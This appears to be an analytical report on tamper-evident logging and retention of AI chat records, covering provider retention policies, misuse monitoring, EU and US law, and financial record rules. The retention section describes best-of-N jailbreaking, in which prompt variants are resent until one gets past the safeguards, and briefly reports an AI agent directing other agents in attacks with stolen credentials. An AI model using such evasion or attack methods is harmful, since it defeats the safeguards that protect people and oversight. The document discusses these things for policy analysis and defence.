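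CORDE's guarantees depend on the TEE working as its manufacturer promises, and Shiina and colleagues exclude attacks that infer secrets from timing or other side effects of the processor. Users also have to trust any software that the checking tool doesn't inspect, including the program that runs the model, and they need someone competent to review the code.

CORDE also relies on the provider fearing detection. The provider could declare a message in a code that only it can read, and the user would see a meaningless string. Shiina and colleagues assume that the provider would avoid this because the string stays in the log for others to examine. They also assume that it would avoid attacks that cause a visible error, but a user can't always distinguish such an attack from an ordinary crash. A provider that badly wanted to hide a disclosure might shut down the log service and blame a fault.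 If too many of the log's machines fail, users can no longer retrieve and verify their old declarations. The log software can split a recovery key among several parties, but CORDE doesn't rely on this.

CORDE would not settle the mortgage dispute either. A reply that goes only to the user is not a disclosure under its rules, so the log would not contain the assistant's answer about the fee.

### Proofs about records nobody shows

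A company can also use zero-knowledge proofs to answer an auditor's questions about stored records without revealing the records. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) presents a working system for auditing decisions such as loan approvals. When a customer applies, she and the bank sign what they send each other. She then sends the auditor a hash of her application, the decision and a random value. The auditor collects these hashes but never sees an application.

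At the audit, the bank proves that its approval rates for two groups, such as men and women, differ by no more than an agreed limit. A dishonest bank could invent applications to improve its figures, so the auditor selects the same number from each group at random. For each one, the bank proves that it matches the customer's hash and that the certified model made the decision. If the bank has distorted the difference in approval rates by ε, and the auditor checks ν applications from each group, the chance of catching it is at least:

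1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

With 3,800 checks per group, a bank that distorted the difference by one percentage point would escape detection about five times in a billion, and one that distorted it by a quarter of a point would escape at most about 0.9 per cent of the time. The audit took about 5,000 seconds on a laptop with a simple statistical model, and each application took about a quarter of a second to process. The times for the largest neural networks are estimates. The auditor learns how many applicants belong to each group but nothing about individuals. The method assumes that the bank, the auditor and the customers don't conspire.

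OATH works for models that give a score, not for those that write text. A safety filter gives a score, so a provider might adapt the method to show that its filter doesn't refuse one group's requests more often than another's. The provider would have to know which group each user belonged to, which is itself sensitive information.

Proofs for language models usually protect the provider's secrets, not the user's. Song's design hides the model and the system prompt, but whoever checks the proof must see the user's request and the answer. Song also points out that when an honest provider can't produce a proof, the failure can reveal something about the model's hidden values. *VeriRouter* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took 21.92 seconds on average to prove that a service had chosen a model according to its secret rules, and its proofs also hide the service's data from its customers.

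Zero-knowledge proofs can also help a user who has evidence against a log. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) describes how to prove that a log broke its promise to add a certificate, without revealing which certificate. If the log is ordered by time, the user can prove that the promise dates from between two entries with consecutive numbers, which shows that the certificate was left out. A customer with a receipt could use the same idea to report a record missing from a time-ordered log of AI use without telling a regulator which conversation it was.

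### The designs compared

A lost key usually destroys evidence, while a leaked one usually exposes the user.

| Design | What it hides, and from whom | Evidence it gives up | If a key or salt is lost | If a key or salt leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash without a salt | Long, unusual text, from readers of the log | The text, unless someone keeps a copy | No secret to lose | No secret to leak, but anyone can guess short text |
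| Salted hash | All text, from anyone without the salt | The text, unless someone keeps a copy and the salt | Nobody can check the text | Others can test guesses against that record |
| Commitment for each field | The fields not shown, from the auditor | Context from the hidden fields | Nobody can check that field | Others can guess that field |
| One key per record, destroyed later | The text, from anyone without the key, and later from everyone | The text after the key is gone, unless the customer keeps it with its salt | The text is lost early | A thief who has the encrypted text can read it |
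| Key split two of three ways | Stored text, from any single holder | Quick access, or all access if two holders refuse | One lost share does no harm; two make the records unreadable | One leaked share reveals nothing; two open the records |
| Figuera's encrypted receipts | What the agent did, from the public and the log's operator | The full request and result, since receipts contain only hashes | The owner can't read past receipts | The owner's key exposes past receipts; a service's key allows forgeries |
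| CORDE | Conversations, from the provider, except what the system declares | Answers that went only to the user | Users can't verify old declarations or reopen saved chats | The conversation key exposes saved chats; the log's key allows false declarations |
| OATH | Applications and the model, from the auditor | Individual decisions, since the auditor sees only group figures | The bank can't match its records to the customers' hashes | Others can test guesses against the hashes |

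## Deciding who holds the content: provider, customer or nobody

CORDE and split keys limit who can read a stored conversation. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and their business customers argued over whether the provider should store the conversation at all.

Strict rules govern who may see clients' information in regulated industries, so businesses there often want zero data retention, under which the provider does not store their prompts and answers. The name is a slight overstatement, since Anthropic still kept the results of its safety classifiers for such customers and could store their text when needed to comply with the law or combat misuse.

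### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days on its most capable models, which it calls Mythos-class. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the rule applied on every platform that offered the models, including the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It changed nothing for consumers, whose chats Anthropic already stored. Businesses with zero retention could keep that arrangement for older models, but Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that they could not opt out of retention for the new ones, whatever their contracts said.

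Anthropic's reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt and hopes that one gets past the safeguards. If each variation has a 1 per cent chance, 300 of them have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A filter that keeps no record of the requests it has checked can't link the 300 together. Larger operations are even harder to spot. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites one that Anthropic documented in September, which targeted about 50 organisations. In that operation, an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

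Anthropic's employees could read a stored conversation only if a safety system had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers read these conversations, using software that prevented copying and exporting. Anthropic deleted the text after 30 days, unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required the company to keep it. Another version of the policy had a broader exception, for anything that Anthropic's automated safety systems had flagged. Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an August 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

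Anthropic also said that it recorded every access in a "tamper-proof" log that reviewers could not suppress or modify. This log protects customers against a curious or dishonest reviewer. It records who read a conversation, so it would not reveal a change to the conversation itself. It offers less protection against Anthropic itself, unless someone outside the company holds a copy of the log or a commitment to it.

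Many business customers objected. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a consultant who works with Anthropic as saying that companies had an "almost allergic reaction". In July the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir warned businesses that they risked giving away their know-how to AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic say they do not train models on business customers' data. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its secret questions.

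In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that requiring data logs would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but it still considered the requirement essential.

### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI did not follow Anthropic. Instead, on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system described in its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that a provider has to look at several interactions together. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access and what security tools can detect. Each question could come from an ordinary researcher, but together they may point to a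 planned attack.

For a bank with zero retention, the system works roughly like this:

1. The bank sends a request to the model, and OpenAI's existing filters check it on its own.
2. The prompt and the answer go into storage that the bank controls.
3. OpenAI's automated systems read related interactions together and look for patterns of misuse.
4. If they find one, the bank receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
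5. OpenAI decides whether to act, for example by restricting the account. The bank can investigate in its own records and may send OpenAI the text if it wants to appeal.

The software in step 3 has to read the unencrypted text, so OpenAI can promise only that its staff cannot see the content. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* stresses this distinction between staff and systems for both companies. The signal in step 4 reveals very little. If OpenAI used 20 categories and four levels of severity, an alert could take only 80 values, and nobody could reconstruct a conversation from one of them.

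OpenAI began rolling the system out on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. The data rules that OpenAI publishes for developers contain several exceptions to zero retention:

| Arrangement | When it applies | What OpenAI keeps | Who at OpenAI may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer qualifies and sets up its own storage | No prompts or answers | Nobody |
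| Private Retention, formerly "Eyes Off" | OpenAI withdraws zero retention for a particular model and customer | Encrypted text on servers that OpenAI manages | Nobody, unless the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI considers it necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks | Text that its classifiers flag | Human reviewers |
| Suspected child abuse images | Always, even with zero retention | The image | Human reviewers |

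OpenAI has to notify a customer in writing before it applies Private Retention or Safety Retention. A company that chose OpenAI to avoid retention could therefore lose that protection for the newest model. Even then, OpenAI might not have a complete record, because for at least some services it describes Private Retention as covering flagged content and a sample of requests. The answer about the repayment fee would probably not be kept.

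Outsiders could not check OpenAI's claims at the time of the preview, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out. OpenAI has since published a technical paper, and its data rules refer customers to it. A bank can check part of the arrangement itself, because its cloud account can log each time OpenAI's software opens the stored text. But that log can't show what the software does with the text afterwards.

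Attestation could identify the program that reads the text, and independent reviewers could examine that program to confirm that it sends out only a category and a severity. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, includes remote attestation among the technologies that can give stronger guarantees than a written policy. Tetali also lists difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates. An update changes the program's measurement, so someone would have to review every new version before the bank could rely on the attestation.

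### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The Stack reported that the day after OpenAI's preview, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic wrote on X that his company was working on a similar system with more than 100 customers. Anthropic announced the system on 1 September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customers it had consulted included a group representing the security chiefs of the largest US banks.

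A bank that uses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can keep its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or answers, and the bank's staff investigate. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the bank pays its cloud company for storage and data transfers.

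The public beta opened in November, and Bonifacic (2026) reported on it on the 23rd in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the text has reached the customer's storage. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's own service, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stay in its environment.

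CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* calls the change a reversal, but somebody still has to keep the text. In late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed retention for at least 30 days as the default. As a temporary step towards the new system, eligible customers could use the Fable models with zero retention, but only for internal business applications. Anthropic could also withdraw the option. The bank's mortgage assistant might not qualify because it serves the public.

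### Who could reconstruct the exchange eight months later?

In one harmful exchange, the assistant gives the wrong answer about the repayment fee. In another, a bank employee uses the model over several weeks to plan a break-in at a rival company. Eight months later, an outsider (the ombudsman in the first case, the rival's lawyer in the second) wants to know what the model wrote, but whoever holds the text would prefer to keep it secret.

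If the provider holds the text for 30 days, the mortgage answer was deleted about seven months ago. Misuse classifiers aren't built to detect wrong statements about fees, so none would have flagged it for longer storage. The employee's conversations might survive if a classifier flagged them in time, and a court could then order the provider to produce them. But the provider could first alter the text to hide what its model had written, and no outsider would have an earlier hash to compare it with.

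If the bank holds the text, it can keep it for as long as it likes. The Stack reports that customers of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards store the data under their own retention policies. If the assistant handles 50,000 exchanges a day at 10 kilobytes each, eight months of text would take up about 120 gigabytes and cost around $3 a month to store at typical cloud prices. That expense would not stop the bank from keeping the evidence, but the bank also has the most to lose from it. The bank controls the files, the keys and the audit log, so it could delete or edit the mortgage answer, and the provider would have no copy of the original to dispute the change with.

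With zero retention and no customer storage, the provider has nothing to hand over. The ombudsman would depend on the customer's own copy and on whatever the bank's app had logged, since zero retention binds only the provider.

| Who holds the text | Fee answer after eight months | Break-in plan after eight months | What an unwilling holder can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, for 30 days | Deleted | Available only if flagged or under a legal hold | Alter the text, or let it expire |
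| Customer, in its own cloud | Available if the bank kept it | Available if the bank kept it | Delete or edit the text |
| Nobody | Only in the user's copy or the bank's own logs | Only in the employee's copy or the bank's own logs | Nothing further, since there is no holder |

None of these arrangements lets an outsider reconstruct the exchange against the holder's wishes. In the break-in case, OpenAI's record of the alert's category and severity would help a little, if OpenAI still had it. The rival's lawyer could learn that the bank had received a serious cyber alert in a certain week, and could ask a court to order the bank to explain it. That record would not help in the mortgage case, because there would be no alert.

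OpenAI and Anthropic built these systems to detect misuse, so this is not a fault in the design. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia likewise says that Private Safety Processing is not a forensic record for businesses and that OpenAI has never claimed it is. In his view, zero retention moves the burden of keeping evidence to the customer.

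### Adding a commitment held by a third party

Both systems already contain most of what a tamper-evident record needs, since the provider's software handles every exchange and the customer stores the text. A few steps would turn this into evidence:

1. Before the text leaves the provider, its software computes a salted hash of each exchange and adds it to a Merkle tree.
2. The bank stores the text together with the salt.
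3. Every evening the provider sends a signed tree head to an independent custodian, which never sees any text.
4. In a dispute, the bank has to produce text and a salt that match the hash. The provider supplies the inclusion proof.

The bank could then no longer edit the mortgage answer undetected, and the provider could not replace the hash. The two companies could still agree on a false record on the day itself, so the customer would also need a receipt.

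The bank could still delete the text, although the ombudsman could draw conclusions from its absence if the bank had a duty to keep it. To rule out deletion, the bank could use the write-once setting that some cloud services offer, which prevents even the account's owner from deleting a file before a set date. Alternatively, the bank could send an encrypted copy to an outside party, with the key split among several holders.

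The provider would also have to keep a hash for each exchange, and a customer with a strict policy might object that zero retention should mean no trace at all.

### The case for each arrangement

The best argument for letting the provider hold the text is that the customer may be the attacker. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, alerts go to the customer, so a front company set up to attack others would receive the warnings about its own behaviour. Anthropic can still enforce its rules, but its staff would not have the text they need to tell an attack from a false alarm. A provider that holds everyone's traffic can also compare activity across customers. Suppose an attacker uses stolen credentials from five companies and sends a fifth of the requests through each. The provider could piece together the whole attack, while each company would have only a fifth of the requests in its records.

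The strongest argument against letting the provider hold the content is that nobody can steal, subpoena or misuse text that the provider does not have. In the New York Times case, the order to preserve ChatGPT's output did not cover customers with zero retention. A law firm may also be unable to let an AI company's staff read privileged material, even to clear up a false alarm, whereas its own staff already have permission. Storing the content with the customer gives only some of this protection. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company has addressed whether a court could reach a customer's logs in a lawsuit against the provider.

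Gogia argues that the companies differ mainly over how much raw text an investigation needs. He points out that any system that detects behaviour over time has to retain some information. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the content and the provider to keep the alert. Anthropic's later system moved it close to OpenAI's position. This suggests that Anthropic came to regard customer storage as good enough for most of the misuse it worries about, though it may also have moved because it was losing business.

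For ordinary disputes such as the one over the mortgage, customer storage with an outside commitment seems the better choice. It can keep the text for longer than 30 days without giving the provider's staff access to it. It works less well for serious crimes by the customer, because the suspect would hold the evidence.

### Companies that run the model themselves

Some companies want to avoid the dispute. Forlini reports growing interest in "sovereign AI", which for a business can mean downloading an open model and running it on its own machines or in its own cloud account. No outside provider then sees the prompts, so none can store them, hand them to a court or change how long they are kept. Rob Gregory, the security chief of the consultancy Optiv, told Forlini that companies are "trading control for responsibility". Running their own model takes more expertise, and open models may lag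 behind in areas such as coding and financial analysis.

If the bank ran the mortgage assistant itself, it would be both deployer and provider, and the ombudsman would have no second company's log to compare with the bank's. Nobody outside the bank would issue a receipt or raise an alert, and the bank could switch off the filters as well as the record-keeping.

An auditor could recompute a disputed answer from an open model without asking a provider for access, because anyone can download the weights. The bank would still have to supply the full prompt and settings, along with a commitment to them made on the day of the answer.

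## Setting how long to keep records

A bank that stores its assistant's conversations also has to decide when to delete them. Any period under eight months would be too short for the mortgage customer, but each extra month leaves more conversations for a thief to steal or a court to demand. EU law sets a minimum period for some AI logs and requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. US federal rules let agencies discard many of their employees' prompts.

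### Logging under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or assessing whether someone can afford a loan, and AI in certain regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices.

Article 12 concerns the design of the system. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log has to help companies identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The article doesn't mention prompts, answers or filter decisions, so each company has to work out which events to log. It lists minimum fields only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces:

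- when each use started and ended;
- the database the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the people who verified the result.

A log with only these fields could leave out the image of anyone the system failed to match. It would be of little use to an investigator who wanted to know why the system had missed a suspect.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*; European Commission, *Article 26*). Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law requires.

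The act defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A bank that builds a loan-scoring tool on a rented model could therefore be both provider and deployer. The company that rents out the model might then have no duty under these articles to keep a second log.

The logging duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 and August 2027, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. According to the law firm Cooley, these amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026.

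| System | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems | Only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A recruitment firm that starts using a screening tool in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without these duties, as long as nobody changes its design significantly.

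The mortgage assistant probably falls outside the rules, because explaining a fee is different from assessing whether someone can afford a loan. Even if the rules applied, the six-month minimum would end two months before the customer complained. The minimum is also much shorter than the enforcement period. Under the amendments, the EU's AI Office has up to five years after an infringement to fine a company it supervises, and by then the company may have lawfully deleted the logs that would have revealed the infringement.

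### Whether the act requires tamper evidence

None of the three articles mentions hash chains, Merkle roots, signatures or any other protection against later changes to logs. Vendors of secure logs still often present their products as the way to comply with Article 12. TensorTrail's *EU AI Act Article 12*, for example, lists these three features among the ways its product meets the article's requirements. The features could help a company defend its logs in a dispute.

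The closest general duty is in Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. A regulator might conclude from this that a company has to protect its logs from intruders. The article is harder to read as protection against the company itself, which is authorised to open its own files.

Technical standards could add detail. They are voluntary, but a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes an international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which covers the technical side, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, which connects it to the act. Neither was final in June 2026. The European standards bodies' catalogue entry for *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (CEN-CENELEC,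 2025) gives June 2027 as the publication date.

The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has a clause on "log protection, life cycle coverage and privacy". It shares a page with the clause on storage and retention, which leaves little room for detailed rules on hash trees or witnesses. EU law does not currently require a tamper-evident log, though a later standard might recommend one.

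### Duties to delete

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation). The company may keep that data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires (storage limitation). The regulation doesn't specify a number of days, so the bank has to choose a period and be able to justify it.

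People can also ask a company to erase their data, for example because the company no longer needs it. The company normally has a month to respond. It can refuse if the law requires it to keep the data, or if it needs the data to bring or defend a legal claim.

Suppose a rejected loan applicant asks the bank two months later to erase everything about her. The bank can make an exception for the logs that the AI Act requires it to keep, but that exception doesn't cover the full text of her chats if the logs would serve their purpose without the text.

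The exception for legal claims is harder to apply. If the bank could use it just because any conversation might end in a lawsuit, it would never have to erase anything. The bank would have a better case if it could show what kinds of claim customers bring and how long they have to bring them.

If the bank no longer needs a conversation but a customer needs it for a legal claim, the GDPR also lets her require the bank to store it and stop using it for most other purposes. She has to ask before the bank deletes it, so the bank should tell customers how long it keeps their chats.

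### Whether a leftover hash is personal data

Deleting the text from a tamper-evident log leaves a hash behind. In April 2025 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published guidelines on blockchains for consultation. A provider's log raises the same difficulty with deletion, even if it isn't a blockchain, because later proofs depend on old entries.

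The EDPB advised against storing personal data on a blockchain if this conflicts with data protection principles. An operator that needs a ledger can put a salted hash or another commitment on it and keep the text elsewhere. If the operator later deletes the text and the salt, what remains on the ledger no longer identifies anyone. The EDPB said that technical impossibility does not excuse ignoring the GDPR, and warned that an operator that had not planned for deletion might have to delete the whole chain. A provider that had logged readable prompts on the chain could then lose its evidence for millions of conversations when it had to erase one.

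Five months later, in *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on data that only some people can connect to a person. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the SRB could match the codes to the names. The EU's data protection supervisor found that the SRB should have told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte would receive their comments.

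The court held that whether coded data are personal data can depend on who holds them. They may be personal data for the SRB, which can identify the people who commented, but not for a recipient with no reasonable means of doing so. However, the duty to inform people depends on whether the organisation that collects the data can identify them. The SRB could do so when it collected the comments, so whether Deloitte could made no difference to that duty.

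For the mortgage customer, the answer therefore depends on who has the commitment and what else they can obtain:

| Holder | What it can use | Likely status of the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| The bank, before deletion | The text, the salt and the account number | Personal data |
| An outside custodian, before deletion | The commitment only | Probably not personal data for the custodian, if it can't obtain the salt |
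| The bank, after destroying the key and all links to the customer | The commitment only | Probably no longer personal data |
| The bank, after destroying the key but keeping the account number | The commitment and the account number | Still personal data, because the entry shows that she had a conversation |

The bank should tell its customers about the custodian in any case, as the ruling suggests. It also has to look for less obvious links to a customer, because destroying the key isn't enough if a billing database lists the commitment's entry number beside the customer's name.

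The customer's receipt complicates the third case. If it contains the salt and she has kept the text, she can connect the commitment to her conversation, and so can anyone who gets her phone. This seems a poor reason to make the bank rebuild its log, because the link is useful to her and the bank doesn't control it. But neither the guidelines nor the ruling settles this question, and a cautious bank would keep treating the commitment as personal data with a fixed deletion date.

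Someone may one day break the encryption, so the bank should also delete the encrypted files it can reach and rely on key destruction only for old backups.

A longer salt can protect the commitment against future computers. With a 128-bit salt and a 256-bit hash, someone with unlimited computing power could try every salt with every likely prompt, and almost certainly only the true prompt would match. With a 512-bit salt, about 2²⁵⁶ salts would match each possible prompt, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't reveal which one the customer wrote. Storing a 512-bit salt for each of 10 million records takes 640 megabytes instead of 160, until the bank deletes the salts.

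### Whether the EU could require a log of every chat

A law requiring every provider to keep every chat would solve the customer's problem, but EU courts have rejected similar duties for telephone and internet companies. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice struck down a directive that required these companies to keep records of who communicated with whom, when and from where, for a period each EU country could set between six months and two years. The court objected that the directive covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no link to crime, and did not properly limit access to the records.

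In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), the court applied the same reasoning to national laws. It allowed some exceptions in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020). A country facing a serious threat to national security may order general retention for a limited time, and authorities may require companies to keep data about particular groups or places, or to preserve existing data quickly after a crime. In *SpaceNet* (2022), the court rejected a German general retention law even though it required companies to keep location data for only four weeks and other traffic data for only ten.

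A duty to keep the full text of every AI chat would be more intrusive than any of these laws. The 2006 directive did not cover the content of communications, and the court relied on this in 2014 when it found that the directive left the essence of the right to privacy intact. AI chats often contain health information, and the duty would cover people who are neither suspected of anything nor involved in a dispute.

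Supporters of such a duty could reply that the telecoms cases concerned records kept for the police and intelligence services, whereas a law on AI chats could serve customers and bar the police from using the records. An AI provider also takes part in the conversation, while a telephone company only carries it. Many providers already store chats for their own purposes. EU law already requires investment firms to record certain client calls, so compulsory recording of content can be lawful.

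These differences matter, but they may not be enough. The court treats compulsory storage as an interference with privacy even if nobody reads the data, and a ban on police access would last only until lawmakers changed it. The rule for investment firms covers a narrow type of conversation. A duty to keep the full text of every chat would therefore probably fail in court, while one limited to high-risk decisions would have a better chance.

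A general duty to keep only commitments would be easier to defend. In a second *La Quadrature du Net* case in 2024, the court accepted general retention of internet addresses, even to tackle copyright infringement, as long as companies kept them strictly separate from other data so that nobody could draw precise conclusions about people's private lives. Salted commitments without account numbers or exact times would reveal even less, though the customer would still need to get the text from somewhere else.

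### US federal employees

In the United States, the Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their decisions. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (21 August 2026), whether AI material is a federal record depends on what the agency does with it, such as relying on it in a decision, using it for official business or circulating it. Using an AI platform does not by itself create a record.

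In the guidance's first example, an employee asks a chatbot questions for a research paper and leaves its history feature on. She then changes the subject of the paper and never uses or shares the answers. Her prompts and the answers are probably not records. In the second example, an agency logs everything its employees do on its AI platform. When its security department suspects an employee of misusing resources and saves that person's log for an investigation, the saved log becomes a record.

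Even a prompt that counts as a record may not be kept for long. If an agency needs a record for less than 180 days, and doesn't need it to meet a financial or legal obligation, it can destroy the record once it has no further use for it. It can destroy an "intermediary" record, which is one used to produce another record, as soon as the later record exists.

Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, argue that agencies shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI interactions. Suppose an official asks a chatbot whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit, reads "no" and writes the refusal in her own words. Because she relied on the answer, it may well be a record. But she may never save it, and according to the National Archives, an agency hasn't necessarily "received" text that stays only on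 a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude. If she does save it, the agency might classify it as an intermediary record and destroy it once the refusal letter exists. On appeal, the claimant could see the letter but not the question that led to it.

The guidance has a reasonable aim, because agencies have never had to keep every rough note. Will (2026), in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, quotes an official who said the government had more than 3.4 million AI users in May. If each wrote ten prompts a day, keeping them all would require agencies to store and sort more than 34 million prompts daily, most of them trivial.

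Keeping all prompts for a fixed period would avoid relying on each employee's judgement. The agency could store them automatically for a year and decide within that time which to keep longer. Agencies already have a similar option for messages. The National Archives' *Recordkeeping Requirements for Records Created on Third-Party Messaging Applications* (2025) describes tools that can capture every message on apps such as Signal. But an agency would still control its own prompt log, and the guidance on AI sets no policy on security. An outsider would therefore need an early commitment to the log's contents to rule out later changes.

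A separate law, the Presidential Records Act, covers the president. In *Trump's AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records*, Dille (2026) reported in November that two leading House Democrats were pressing for records of Donald Trump's AI use.

### A schedule for the mortgage assistant

Suppose the bank is in the EU, stores its assistant's conversations itself and sends a signed tree head to an independent custodian every evening. Its customers have three years to bring a claim. No law prescribes the following schedule, but the bank could justify each period under the GDPR:

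| Record | Period | Reason | Effect for the answer disputed after eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content: the prompt and answer, encrypted with their salts | 13 months | Covers one annual mortgage statement, plus a month to complain | The ombudsman can read the answer |
| Identifying metadata: account number and exact time | 13 months | The bank needs them to find a conversation, but they can expose the customer | The bank can find the right entry |
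| Other metadata: date, model version, filter decision, system prompt version | Three years | Helps the bank find the period in which a fault affected customers | The ombudsman can see which versions were in use |
| Commitments and signed tree heads | Three years | Customers can prove their own copies are genuine until their claims expire | The ombudsman can check that nobody changed the answer |
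| Flagged cases: complaints and confirmed serious misuse | Until the case and any appeal end, with a review every six months | The bank or the customer needs the material for a claim or investigation | The complaint stops the deletion due in month 13 |

Keeping all text for the full three years would protect more customers but expose more people. At 50,000 exchanges a day, a thief with the archive and its keys could read about 20 million exchanges under the 13-month rule and about 55 million under the three-year rule.

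The 13-month period is the most debatable choice. A customer might ask about a fee today and repay her loan two years later, when the bank no longer has the text. The assistant's app could let her save an answer for the full three years, or export it with its receipt. The bank should also compare the period with how long past complaints took to arrive. If a tenth of complaints about fees arrived after 13 months, it would have good reason to keep conversations about fees longer.

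If the customer had asked the bank in month three to erase the conversation, and the bank had no claim to defend, the bank would have destroyed the key long before month eight. The bank should therefore offer her a copy with the salt and the proof before it deletes anything.

Misuse filters sometimes flag harmless conversations, so a flag alone should not extend the retention period. A trained employee could review each flagged conversation within 30 days and return false alarms to the normal schedule. Otherwise, an inaccurate filter could cause thousands of harmless conversations about debt or illness to be kept for years.

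The bank's deletion program should check the list of open cases immediately before it destroys a key, because destroying a key is irreversible. It should also enter each deletion in the tamper-evident log. If the bank destroyed the key in month nine and blamed routine deletion, the log would show that the complaint came before the deletion and that the key was not due to be destroyed for another four months.

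## What financial record-keeping shows

Certificate logs are the main precedent for the cryptography of inference records, but financial regulation offers more experience of making companies keep records they would rather not have. US brokers have had to follow record-keeping schedules since at least 1948, while no law prescribes the bank's schedule for its mortgage assistant.

### Rule 17a-4

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applies Rule 17a-4 to broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. The current text, in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, sets a separate minimum period for each type of record:

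| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Daily record of trades and main ledgers | Six years |
| Business communications sent and received, including internal ones | Three years |
| Terms of a customer's account | Six years after the account closes |
| Compliance manuals | Three years after the firm stops using them |
| Reports that check accounts for unusual activity | 18 months |
| Articles of incorporation | The life of the firm |

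For the first two types, the firm must keep the most recent two years of records easily accessible. Suppose a customer asked a US broker's assistant whether she could sell a fund without an exit fee. The reply would be a business communication, so the broker would still need to have it eight months later.

Brokers once had to store electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as WORM (write once, read many). The SEC (2022) amended the rule to let them instead use a system that allows changes if it keeps a complete audit trail. Brokers had to comply with the amended rule from May 2023. The trail must include every change and deletion, when it was made, who made it (if a person did) and enough information to recreate the original. If an employee changed "no exit fee" to a warning, the system would have to keep the old wording, her name and the time of the edit.

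The rule also requires the system to verify automatically that its storage processes are complete and accurate. But neither option requires hashes or a commitment held by someone outside the firm, so an executive who controlled the software could have someone rewrite the audit trail without detection.

### Access without the firm's help

Well-protected records are of little use if the firm refuses to hand them over. The SEC used to require every broker with electronic records to engage an outside party that could download them and had promised in writing to give regulators the information needed to download them. Since the 2022 amendments, a broker can appoint one of its own executives instead. Whoever signs the promise must download the records for the regulator if the firm does not. The executive can name up to two deputies and three technical specialists.

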